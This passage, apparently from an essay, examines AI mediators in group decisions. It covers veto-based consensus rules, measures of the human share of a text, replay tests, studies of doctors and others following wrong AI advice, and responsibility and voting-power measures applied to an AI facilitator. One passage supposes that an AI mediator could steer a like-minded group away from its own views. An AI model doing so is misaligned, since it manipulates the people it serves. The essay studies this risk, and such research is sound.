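As a remedy, they propose choosing a statement from the "proportional veto core", a concept Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition that makes up a fraction *t* of the members can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than a fraction 1 − *t* of all the statements. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

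For example, suppose an AI writes six drafts for the committee choosing between plans A and B. Draft 1 supports plan B most strongly, draft 6 supports plan A most strongly, and the others fall in between. The three members who favour B rank the drafts from 1 to 6, and the two who favour A rank them from 6 to 1. The Schulze method picks draft 1, which two members consider the worst.

| Coalition | Share of members | Better drafts needed to block | Drafts it can block |
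|---|---|---|---|
| Three who favour B | 60% | More than 40%, so at least 3 of 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Two who favour A | 40% | More than 60%, so at least 4 of 6 | 1 and 2 |

Only draft 3 is left. It still leans towards the majority's plan, but the minority has avoided the two drafts it liked least. The members could reach the same result by taking turns to strike out the remaining draft they like least. Whatever order they went in, the three in the majority would remove drafts 6, 5 and 4, and the two in the minority would remove drafts 1 and 2.

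An AI can write an almost unlimited number of drafts, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues prove that striking out drafts also works with a large enough random sample of drafts and voters, where it has a high probability of choosing a statement in or near the core. In their simulations, GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, and each voting rule used only 20 of those voters and 20 of 100 statements. They measured each winning statement's distance from the core, with 0 meaning inside it. A veto-based rule averaged 0.0014 or less on each of six topics, while the Schulze method averaged between 0.003 and 0.011. These distances are all small, so the guarantee would probably matter most in unusual groups.

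A larger problem appeared when a language model wrote the compromise itself for voters who were all conservative. On abortion, its statements were on average 0.23 from the core when it had read 20 statements written for those voters, and 0.11 when it had read descriptions of the voters instead. The average for the veto-based rule was 0.001. Chooi and colleagues had predicted that models would struggle with such groups because their training aligns them with the general population. If so, an AI mediator might serve a typical group well but steer a like-minded group away from its views.

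A veto can exclude a bad statement but cannot add an idea missing from every draft. Blair and Larson try to address this by building fairness into the writing. Their system considers possible next words and keeps the versions that best fit the opinion of the least satisfied member. On three sets of opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, its statements fitted that member's opinion better than the Habermas Machine's did. However, the same small model wrote the new statements and judged their fit, which may have favoured them, and no participants rated them. Both remedies also assume that the group should seek common ground, which Volpe disputes, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

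### Measuring the human share of a text

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to express the human contribution to a text as a percentage. The method uses a language model to calculate how surprising the text is with and without the human's input. Surprise is measured in bits, and less probable words carry more of them. For example, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. If the human's input raises that probability to 1 in 4, the word carries only 2 bits, so the input accounts for 8 of the 10 bits, or 80%.

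For a whole text, the formula is:

human contribution = 1 − (surprise with the input ÷ surprise without it)

If a statement contains 100 bits of information when the members' opinions are unknown and 40 bits when they are known, the human contribution is 60%. Xie and colleagues designed the measure for one person working with an AI, but a group's opinions could also serve as the input.

In tests, the score fell as people gave the AI less to work with, from a complete draft to polish, to a summary, a title or just a subject. When human judges compared 1,500 pairs of texts, their judgment of which text involved more human contribution matched the scores in 96% of cases. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

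Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that the score can be badly misleading. They gave an AI only a news article's title and eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", and asked it to write an article that included the codes. In one test, adding the codes raised the score by 20 points, so these articles scored higher than ones based on a summary of the key ideas. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scoring model saw the full request and 15% when the codes were hidden from it.

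Random codes have such a large effect because the AI can easily copy them from the request but could almost never guess them otherwise. The same thing could happen by accident in a group. If a member mentions an unusual street name and the AI repeats it, the human share rises even if the statement rejects her argument.

The record may not show who wrote the input. A member might have asked a chatbot to write her opinion, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Amin and colleagues prove that no method can settle who wrote the input from the text and prompt alone. Suppose the same record could reflect a human contribution of either 60% or 0%. An estimate of 30% would be wrong by 30 points either way, and any other estimate could be wrong by more.

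Counting whose words appear in the final statement is simpler, but words and ideas can come from different sources. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AIs work in pairs over 40 rounds to agree on a description of an abstract shape. The AIs were participants, not mediators. When they made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the final words but, by the study's measures, about 36% of the concepts. When they made up three quarters, they contributed all the concepts but about 79% of the words. A word count would have overstated the AIs' influence on ideas in the first case and understated it in the second.

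### The replay test

None of these measures shows what the AI would have written if a member had held a different opinion. A replay test does this by running the AI again. It works as follows:

1. Save the opinions, instructions, settings and exact version of the AI.
2. Run the AI many times without changing anything, and measure how much its statements vary. This is the noise level.
3. Delete one member's opinion, or replace it with the opposite opinion, and run the AI the same number of times.
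4. Restore the original opinions and replace the AI with a different model.
5. Compare the shifts from steps 3 and 4 with the noise level and with each other.

Suppose the committee uses an AI to draft its statement on plans A and B. Ana is one of the three members who favour plan B. The testers generate 20 statements for each version of the inputs. Readers who don't know which version produced a statement rate it from 0 (fully supports plan B) to 100 (fully supports plan A). The table shows invented average ratings for two models.

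| Opinions given to the AI | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: two for A, three for B | 62 | 41 |
| Ana's opinion deleted: two for each | 63 | 49 |
| Ana's opinion reversed: three for A, two for B | 67 | 58 |

If ratings of unchanged reruns have a standard deviation of 6 points, differences of less than about 4 points between two averages could easily be due to chance. With model 1, deleting Ana's opinion therefore has no detectable effect, and reversing it moves the statement by 5 points. Switching to model 2 without changing any opinions moves it by 21 points, about four times as much.

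The rest of the table helps show which model is steering the group, which the 21-point gap alone does not. Model 1's statements favour plan A even when most members prefer B, and they change little when the majority changes. Model 2's statements favour whichever plan has more support, and Ana's opinion makes a difference of up to 17 points. The committee's choice of model therefore affects what the statement recommends and how much Ana influences it. The gap also depends on which replacement model the testers choose, so they should try several.

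Deleting one person's opinion may barely change the statement even if the AI took that opinion into account. If all three supporters of plan B give the same reason, deleting one of their opinions may change nothing, although deleting all three would change the statement completely. Testers should therefore remove groups of similar opinions as well as individual ones. When they reverse an opinion, they should try several wordings, in case the AI responds to the replacement's style rather than its position.

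The replay test is most reliable for the first drafts, because members write their opinions before they have seen anything from the AI. Critiques are harder to replay because members write them about a particular draft. If Ana's new opinion leads to a different first statement, the old critiques may refer to sentences that no longer exist. People might also have voted differently after reading the new statement. The test can therefore measure Ana's influence on what the AI writes, but her influence on the final decision also depends on how the other members respond to it.

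## How readily do people follow an AI that is wrong?

An AI's mistake affects a group's decision only if the members accept it. They can catch the mistake if they check what the AI tells them, but if they accept whatever it writes, the AI in effect decides for them. Researchers study this by giving people wrong advice. In some experiments people follow most of it, and in others less than a tenth. People also reject a lot of correct advice, so relying less on the AI would not always improve their decisions.

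### Commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, members vote on an AI's figure of £50,000 a year for maintaining plan A, when the documents give the cost as £80,000. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The committee makes this error if the AI's summary leaves out a clause that lets the supplier double its prices and nobody reads the contract.

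Most experiments measure only commission errors, in which someone adopts a wrong answer, because these are easy to detect. Omission errors may matter more with an AI facilitator, because a summary leaves out much of what people said.

### Why researchers plant errors

Counting how often people agree with an AI does not show how much the AI influences them. Suppose Ana and an AI separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one. They will therefore agree on about 82, even though Ana never saw the AI's answers.

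Counting shared mistakes has a similar problem, because people might have made the same mistakes alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counts people as over-relying whenever they and the AI both get a question wrong. By that definition, even people who never saw the AI's suggestions can "over-rely" on it, although they did so significantly less than those who saw them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counts a mistake as over-reliance only where reviewers without the AI got the same point right. On that stricter measure, over-reliance affected few cases, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses.

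An AI's natural errors also tend to fall on hard cases, where people would struggle anyway. Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice. Suppose Ana picks the wrong answer 5% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when the researchers have made it wrong. The two sets of cases are equally hard on average, so the advice accounts for the 40-point difference.

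But the researchers also decide how often the AI fails and how obvious its errors are. Planted errors therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, but give little evidence of how often an AI will mislead them in practice. Planting errors in real court cases would also be unethical, though researchers can randomise which judges see the AI's advice.

### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

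weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Ana thinks plan A would cost £40,000 a year to maintain. The AI's estimate is £60,000, and she changes hers to £50,000. She has moved £10,000 of the £20,000 between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she had moved away from the advice, to £36,000, the weight would be −0.2.

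People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk assessments a weight of 0.54. That may be reasonable. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and makes unrelated errors, it makes sense to split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5.

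The formula cannot be used when the advice matches the first estimate, because it would divide by zero. It can also give extreme results when the two are close. If Ana starts at £59,000, hears £60,000 and ends at £62,000, the weight is 3. Researchers often limit such values to between 0 and 1, which can distort the average.

The weight also includes any change Ana would have made to her estimate without the AI. Random assignment solves this problem too, and nobody needs to record a first estimate. Suppose researchers randomly show half of a large group advice of £60,000 and the other half advice of £80,000, and the two halves' final estimates average £50,000 and £58,000. The £20,000 difference in advice has produced an £8,000 difference in estimates, so the average weight is 0.4.

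### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for the cases. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

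Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If those helped as much as they did in the first group, the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three cases with errors, where it would be about 23 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

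However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. If similar doctors would have scored 79% alone, about half of the gap would come from the benefit of good advice and the rest from the harm of bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on mammograms that found much larger differences. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

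Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Wrong advice, which came from the AI's own errors, overturned previously correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts' resulting errors larger. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks will change some answers even without an AI.

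### Do people trust machines more than colleagues?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan and colleagues suggested that its result might be the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors might do just as badly after reading a confident but mistaken opinion from a colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because all of its wrong advice came from an AI.

To settle the question, a trial would need to give other doctors identically worded recommendations but attribute them to a human colleague. If the errors lower scores by 12 points under either label, there is no special bias towards machines. If they lower scores by 12 points when attributed to an AI and by 4 when attributed to a colleague, the label accounts for the other 8. Including a group that receives no advice would also show how much of each gap is harm caused by the wrong advice.

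*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

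The label made little difference. The public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with the AI and 11.1% with the human analyst, and the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. The paper's summary tables give rates about twice as high, so the comparison between labels is more informative than the rates themselves. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they are an imperfect test of Zwaan and colleagues' objection. In the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the public sample came, the differences between types of advice were statistically significant, so people may slightly prefer machines.

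Whether people believe an AI more readily than a colleague matters for choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI will not help much if people are equally credulous about both. But it does not affect who caused the decision. If a doctor would have made the right diagnosis without the AI's mistake, the mistake changed the result, even if the doctor would have believed a colleague just as readily.

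The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. In the easier trials, the rate estimated with a statistical model was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

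Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but the groups differed in other ways. The public answered only 52% of the practice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets answered 77% correctly. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions are a rough measure of skill.

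### Correct advice that people reject

Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian passenger plane as civilian and shot it down.

Kahn and colleagues report that people in their experiment rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice (45.1% against 9.0% of trials for the public, and 44.4% against 3.9% for cadets). But the rejection figures seem to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if they already agreed with it. The public's percentages come from 1,592 trials, which is close to the 1,560 we would expect for all the easier trials with AI advice (702 people × 5 trials × 4/9), including those in which the person and the AI agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often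 people rejected correct advice that contradicted their answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It combines ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases, the person was wrong and the AI was right, and people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In 13% of cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. So in every 100 cases, people missed about 14 correct answers by ignoring good advice and lost about 3 by following bad advice.

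*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Participants departed from the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of trials (the override rate), and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether people are catching the AI's errors.

At the other extreme, Shaw and Nave found that people followed most of an AI's wrong advice, a tendency they call "cognitive surrender". People in their experiments accepted 93% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026).

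This contradicts the figures from Berger and colleagues less than it seems to. Their participants who already had the right answer abandoned it for a wrong one 20% of the time. A count of all wrong answers people accept can also include people who had no view of their own or would have made the same mistake alone.

People with no view of their own may be especially likely to follow a wrong AI. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) summarises an experiment by French and Italian researchers on flawed AI answers. Willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without the AI and 3% with it. Accuracy was 27% without the AI and 9% with it, yet people who used it were more than twice as confident. If a committee member confidently repeats the AI's mistake instead of saying "I don't know", the others may not look for the answer.

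### Attempts to make people more careful

In one experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave paid people for being right and gave them feedback. This changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate.

Giving people more information about the advice has not worked much better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared four interfaces, from one that gave only a recommendation to one that also explained the advice and broke it down by type of data. The share of trials in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but this was because people followed the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. They became no better at telling good advice from bad. With a less accurate AI, the same interface could have made their decisions worse.

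### When everyone receives the same advice

Groups should be able to correct individual mistakes by voting. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if members are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. An AI that advises everyone can make members more accurate, but it can also make their errors more correlated.

Suppose each of the committee's five members is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

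10(0.8³ × 0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

Now suppose all five consult the same AI before voting, and it is right 90% of the time. Each member is right 95% of the time when the AI is right, but only 50% when it is wrong. The table also shows a committee of 15.

| | Each member is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| AI is right (90% of cases) | 95% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
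| AI is wrong (10% of cases) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall with AI | 90.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Each member's accuracy rises by 10.5 points, but the accuracy of the committee of five rises by less than one point. If members were right 90.5% of the time and their errors were still independent, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time. The committee misses most of that possible gain because the AI's mistakes mislead several members at once. In the larger committee, where voting already corrected nearly all errors, the AI reduces accuracy by almost five points.

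A slightly more persuasive AI would also harm the committee of five. If members were right only 40% of the time when the AI was wrong, each would be right 89.5% of the time overall, up from 80% without the AI. But the majority would be right only 93.1% of the time, less often than without the AI. Someone who tested the members one at a time would conclude that the AI had helped.

Adding members does not fix this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which its members are right less than half the time. In the more persuasive case, that happens whenever the AI is wrong, so even an enormous committee would err in 10% of cases. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

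effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

Here *n* is the number of members and *γ* is the correlation between their errors. In the original example *γ* is about 0.21, so the votes of five members vary as much as those of 2.7 independent members.

A group can follow a wrong AI without anyone noticing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people may privately consult the same AI. If all five members of a group ask the same chatbot the night before a meeting, their agreement looks like five separate opinions.

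The example assumes that people's errors are independent before AI is involved, which is often untrue. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The researchers calculated how every possible group of three would have voted. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majorities 70.5%. With AI during the task, the figures were 75.5% and 82.6%. The AI therefore helped groups more than individuals, the opposite of what happened in the example.

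Without AI, the novices tended to fail on the same scans. Each condition had 84 people, and when a novice without AI made an error, an average of 47 of the other 83 made it too. If errors had been spread evenly over the scans, that average would have been about 27. With AI, the average was about 26, compared with 20 for evenly spread errors. The AI seems to have corrected mistakes that many novices shared and introduced fewer new ones. When it was wrong, the novices disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time.

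An AI can thus make a group's errors more alike or less alike, depending on whether it fails on the same cases as the members and whether they notice its mistakes. The novices never met, however, and discussion could either expose an AI's mistake or spread it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied real teams answering questions with two AI advisers. When the teams started with the right answer, the AIs misled them only 1.7% of the time. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to correct a wrong answer. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. The teams treated agreement between the AIs as extra evidence, although two models with similar training can easily make the same mistake.

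### Who should judge first

If members form their own views before they see the AI's, they may be less likely to copy its errors. According to *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a private first judgement can preserve information that the AI's advice would otherwise displace, but early advice can supply knowledge that people lack. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before the AI's answer appears. It does not establish whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first estimate.

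In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared the two orders in groups of four students. Everyone first answered 19 logic puzzles alone. Some groups then discussed each puzzle before seeing a simulated AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. The AI was wrong on six puzzles, all in the second half.

Groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice relied less on the AI. They followed its errors less often but also rejected more of its correct answers. Their accuracy rose from 50% before discussion to 58% after it, and to 75% once they had seen the advice. Groups that saw the advice first went from 58% to 79%. The AI alone scored 68%, and individuals who used it scored 69%.

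The experiment is too small to show which order is better. The paper reports six groups, although its error counts fit seven. Groups that saw the advice first also had two minutes to discuss it, while the others had one, so the extra time could explain their higher score.

Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to the recorded answers in their ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

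The rule works because people who have not seen the AI's answer do not need to judge whether to trust it. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct, whereas people who had already made up their minds adopted its correct advice 34% of the time. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. More of the AI's errors were therefore accepted, and accuracy improved only because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The rule also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, who may account for some of its advantage.

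A committee could use the same idea. Suppose the five members, each right 80% of the time, vote privately before they see the AI's answer. A 5–0 or 4–1 vote stands, and the AI's answer decides a 3–2 vote. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes errors unrelated to theirs, the committee would be right 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% when everyone sees the advice first. The AI would overturn the members' majority in about 7% of decisions, and the committee could identify those decisions from the record of votes.

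## Who made the difference in one particular decision?

After a disputed decision, people usually want to know who caused that particular decision, not how much influence each member has on average. For the committee that voted 4–1 for plan A, one influential measure gives each of the four winning voters a score of 1/2 and the AI's summary a score of 1. The standard measures of voting power give the AI 0 because it has no vote. The AI's score of 1 is correct only if plan B would have won without the AI, which nobody can tell from the voting record.

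### A model of the vote

A structural causal model describes a situation using variables, which stand for things that could have been different, and equations, which specify how one variable depends on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire, with variables for whether lightning strikes, whether an arsonist drops a match and whether the forest burns. In dry conditions, either the lightning or the match is enough to burn the forest. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, only the equation for the fire changes. Everything else, such as the arsonist's motives, goes into background variables, whose values the model takes as given.

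The committee's vote needs seven variables: the summary, the five votes and the result. Suppose Ana and Ben are the members who switched, Carla stayed with plan B, and Dev and Ella favoured plan A from the start. The equations are:

- Ana and Ben each vote for A if they receive the AI's summary, and for B if they do not.
- Dev and Ella vote for A, and Carla votes for B.
- Plan A wins if at least three members vote for it.

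To work out what would have happened otherwise, we use an intervention, which fixes one variable at a new value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. If we remove the summary, Ana and Ben vote for plan B, which wins 3 to 2. The equations work in only one direction, so changing Ana's vote instead would not change the summary.

### How close each vote came to deciding

The simplest test of a cause is whether the result would have been different without it. In a 4–1 vote for plan A, no single vote for the plan passes this test, because changing one would still leave it ahead 3–2. But those four votes were plan A's only support, so it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped cause its victory.

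Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by letting other things change first. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed to make someone pivotal, so that their action alone would change the result. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is pivotal, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters is already pivotal and scores 1. The five losing voters score 0 because their votes did not help cause the victory.

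The table applies the formula to the committee.

| | Other changes needed | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's summary | 0 | 1 |
| Ana, Ben, Dev and Ella | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Carla | Not a cause of plan A's win | 0 |

The scores add up to 3, and in a 6–5 election they would add up to 6, so they are not shares of the decision. They also don't mean that the AI mattered twice as much as Ana. If Ana and Ben had both voted for B, plan B would have won, so the two of them together made as much difference as the summary did. The AI scores higher than either of them because one summary moved two votes. Splitting an effect into parts that add up to the whole requires another method, such as one based on the Shapley value.

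Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also note that a lone voter who wins 1–0 gets the same score as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although each of those 100 could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggested alternatives, such as halving the score for each change needed. Halving would lower each voter's score in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32 but leave the committee's scores unchanged.

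The formula captures part of how people judge responsibility. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum asked 208 people to judge votes in imaginary committees of three or five. People held a member more responsible when the member's vote was closer to being pivotal, but also when it was unexpected, for example because it went against the member's party.

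The number of other contributors matters too. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) described one policy that needed a single vote and got exactly one, and another that needed all five votes and got them. The formula gives every supporter a score of 1 in both cases, but participants rated the lone supporter's vote about 22 points more important, on a scale from 0 to 100, than one of the five votes.

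### A vote that never happened

Anyone with the ballots and the voting rule can work out the members' scores. Working out the AI's score also requires knowing how the members would have voted without it. The table shows three possibilities that all fit the recorded 4–1 vote.

| Without the AI's summary | Result | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben both vote for B | Plan B wins 3–2 | 1 |
| One of them votes for A anyway | Plan A wins 3–2 | 1/2 |
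| Both vote for A anyway | Plan A wins 4–1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the AI changed a vote without changing the result. The AI scores 1/2 because one more member would have had to vote for B for the summary to be decisive. The four winning voters score 1/2 in every row, so an investigator who looked only at the ballots could not tell whether the committee's decision depended on the AI.

Ana's ballot also scores 1/2 whether she thought carefully about the summary or would have followed it whatever it recommended. To tell these cases apart, the model would need variables for what she knew and believed, with equations for how they affected her vote.

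### What people could have known

Someone can cause a bad outcome they had no way to foresee. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

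Suppose Ella votes by secret ballot and thinks it equally likely that two, three or four of her colleagues will also vote for plan A. Her vote would have a degree of responsibility of 1, 1/2 or 1/3 respectively, so her degree of blame is the average, about 0.61. Her actual degree of responsibility is 1/2, because three colleagues voted for plan A too.

The same calculation works for whoever decided to use the AI. Suppose the chair switched it on, believing its summary had a 10% chance of changing the result and would otherwise change no votes. The chair's decision has a degree of responsibility of 1 for plan A, since plan B would have won without it, but a degree of blame of only 0.1. If the supplier had warned that such summaries often change votes, a critic could argue that the chair should have put the chance at 60%, which would raise the degree of blame to 0.6. Chockler and Halpern make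 the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. A court may care more about what the doctor should have known than what the doctor knew.

Some versions of the measure in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) depend even less on who actually made a difference. They assign full responsibility to everyone who votes for a harmful option, because each of these voters risked casting the deciding vote. How the others actually voted doesn't matter. If plan A were harmful, Ella would score 1 instead of 1/2.

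Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. If the AI makes a mistake without asking for help, they hold the AI and the designers of its referral system responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake. They intend this as a standard for how such systems ought to behave, so it can assign responsibility to an AI that made no difference to the outcome.

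### Voting power before anyone votes

Researchers who study constitutions and company boards usually want to know how much power a voting rule gives each member in general, so they use indices that average over possible votes. The two best known are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting.

For example, a committee of three might give the chair two votes and the other members one each, and require three votes to pass a proposal. To calculate the Banzhaf index, we list every winning combination and count its critical members, meaning those whose withdrawal would make it lose. The three winning combinations are the chair with one member, the chair with the other, and all three together. The chair is critical in all of them, while each other member is critical only as the chair's sole partner. The chair therefore holds three of the five critical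 positions.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, we imagine the members joining in support of the proposal one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The pivotal member in each order is the one who first brings the total to at least three votes. The chair is pivotal in the four orders where she comes second or third. Each of the others is pivotal in one order, where the chair comes first and they come second.

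| | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (two votes) | 3/5 = 60% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Each other member (one vote) | 1/5 = 20% | 1/6 = 17% |

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that the results differ because the Banzhaf index gives every combination equal weight, while the Shapley–Shubik index weights combinations by the order in which people join. Unlike degrees of responsibility, the values in each index add up to 100%.

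In the committee choosing between plans A and B, each of the five members has one vote and therefore 20% of the power on both indices. If we add the AI facilitator as a sixth player without a vote, it scores 0 on both, because its support never turns a losing combination into a winning one and it is not pivotal in any order.

That describes the rules correctly, but it doesn't show who determined the choice of plan A. The overview *Voting Power* notes that these indices by design leave out the particular issue, the members' preferences and the arguments they hear. In an actual decision, who agrees with whom can matter more than the voting rule, and a facilitator can influence who agrees.

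The Banzhaf calculation counts every pattern of votes equally, as if each member tossed a coin. A member of the committee of five is pivotal when the other four split 2–2, which happens in 6 of 16 patterns, or 37.5%. Now suppose Ana and Ben always vote for whichever plan the AI's summary favours, while the other three still toss coins. Ana's and Ben's own opinions no longer affect the result. The summary's choice determines it unless the other three all agree, so the summary is decisive in 6 of 8 patterns, or 75%. Carla, Dev and Ella are each pivotal only when the other two of them both oppose the summary's plan, which happens 25% of the time. The AI has no vote, but it is decisive three times as often as any of these three members.

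Real members are rarely so obedient, and a facilitator that influenced them less would be decisive less often. But an index can allow for influence between people. Rusinowska and De Swart (2007) analyse the Hoede–Bakker index, which accounts for members' preferences and the social structure through which they affect each other.

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) connects the two approaches. It defines a player's power after the event as how sensitive the outcome is to that player, and averages this over possible preferences, actions and procedures to get the player's power before the event. The summary's decisive role in the 4–1 vote is an example of power after the event, and the 75% is an average over many cases. Both can be calculated for a player who has no vote.

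### Which alternatives count

Two people who agree on the formula and all the recorded facts can still give the AI different scores if they disagree about what else could have happened. The AI scores 1 if the alternative is no summary, but 0 if the only alternative in the model is a human chair who would also have persuaded Ana and Ben.

A voter's score can even depend on whether the rules allow votes to be split. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the same candidate. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the voter with three can never change the result and scores 0. If they can split their votes, that voter scores 1/2, because three votes would be decisive if the other voter split 4–4. With splitting allowed, a voter with one vote would also score 1/2 against another with a thousand.

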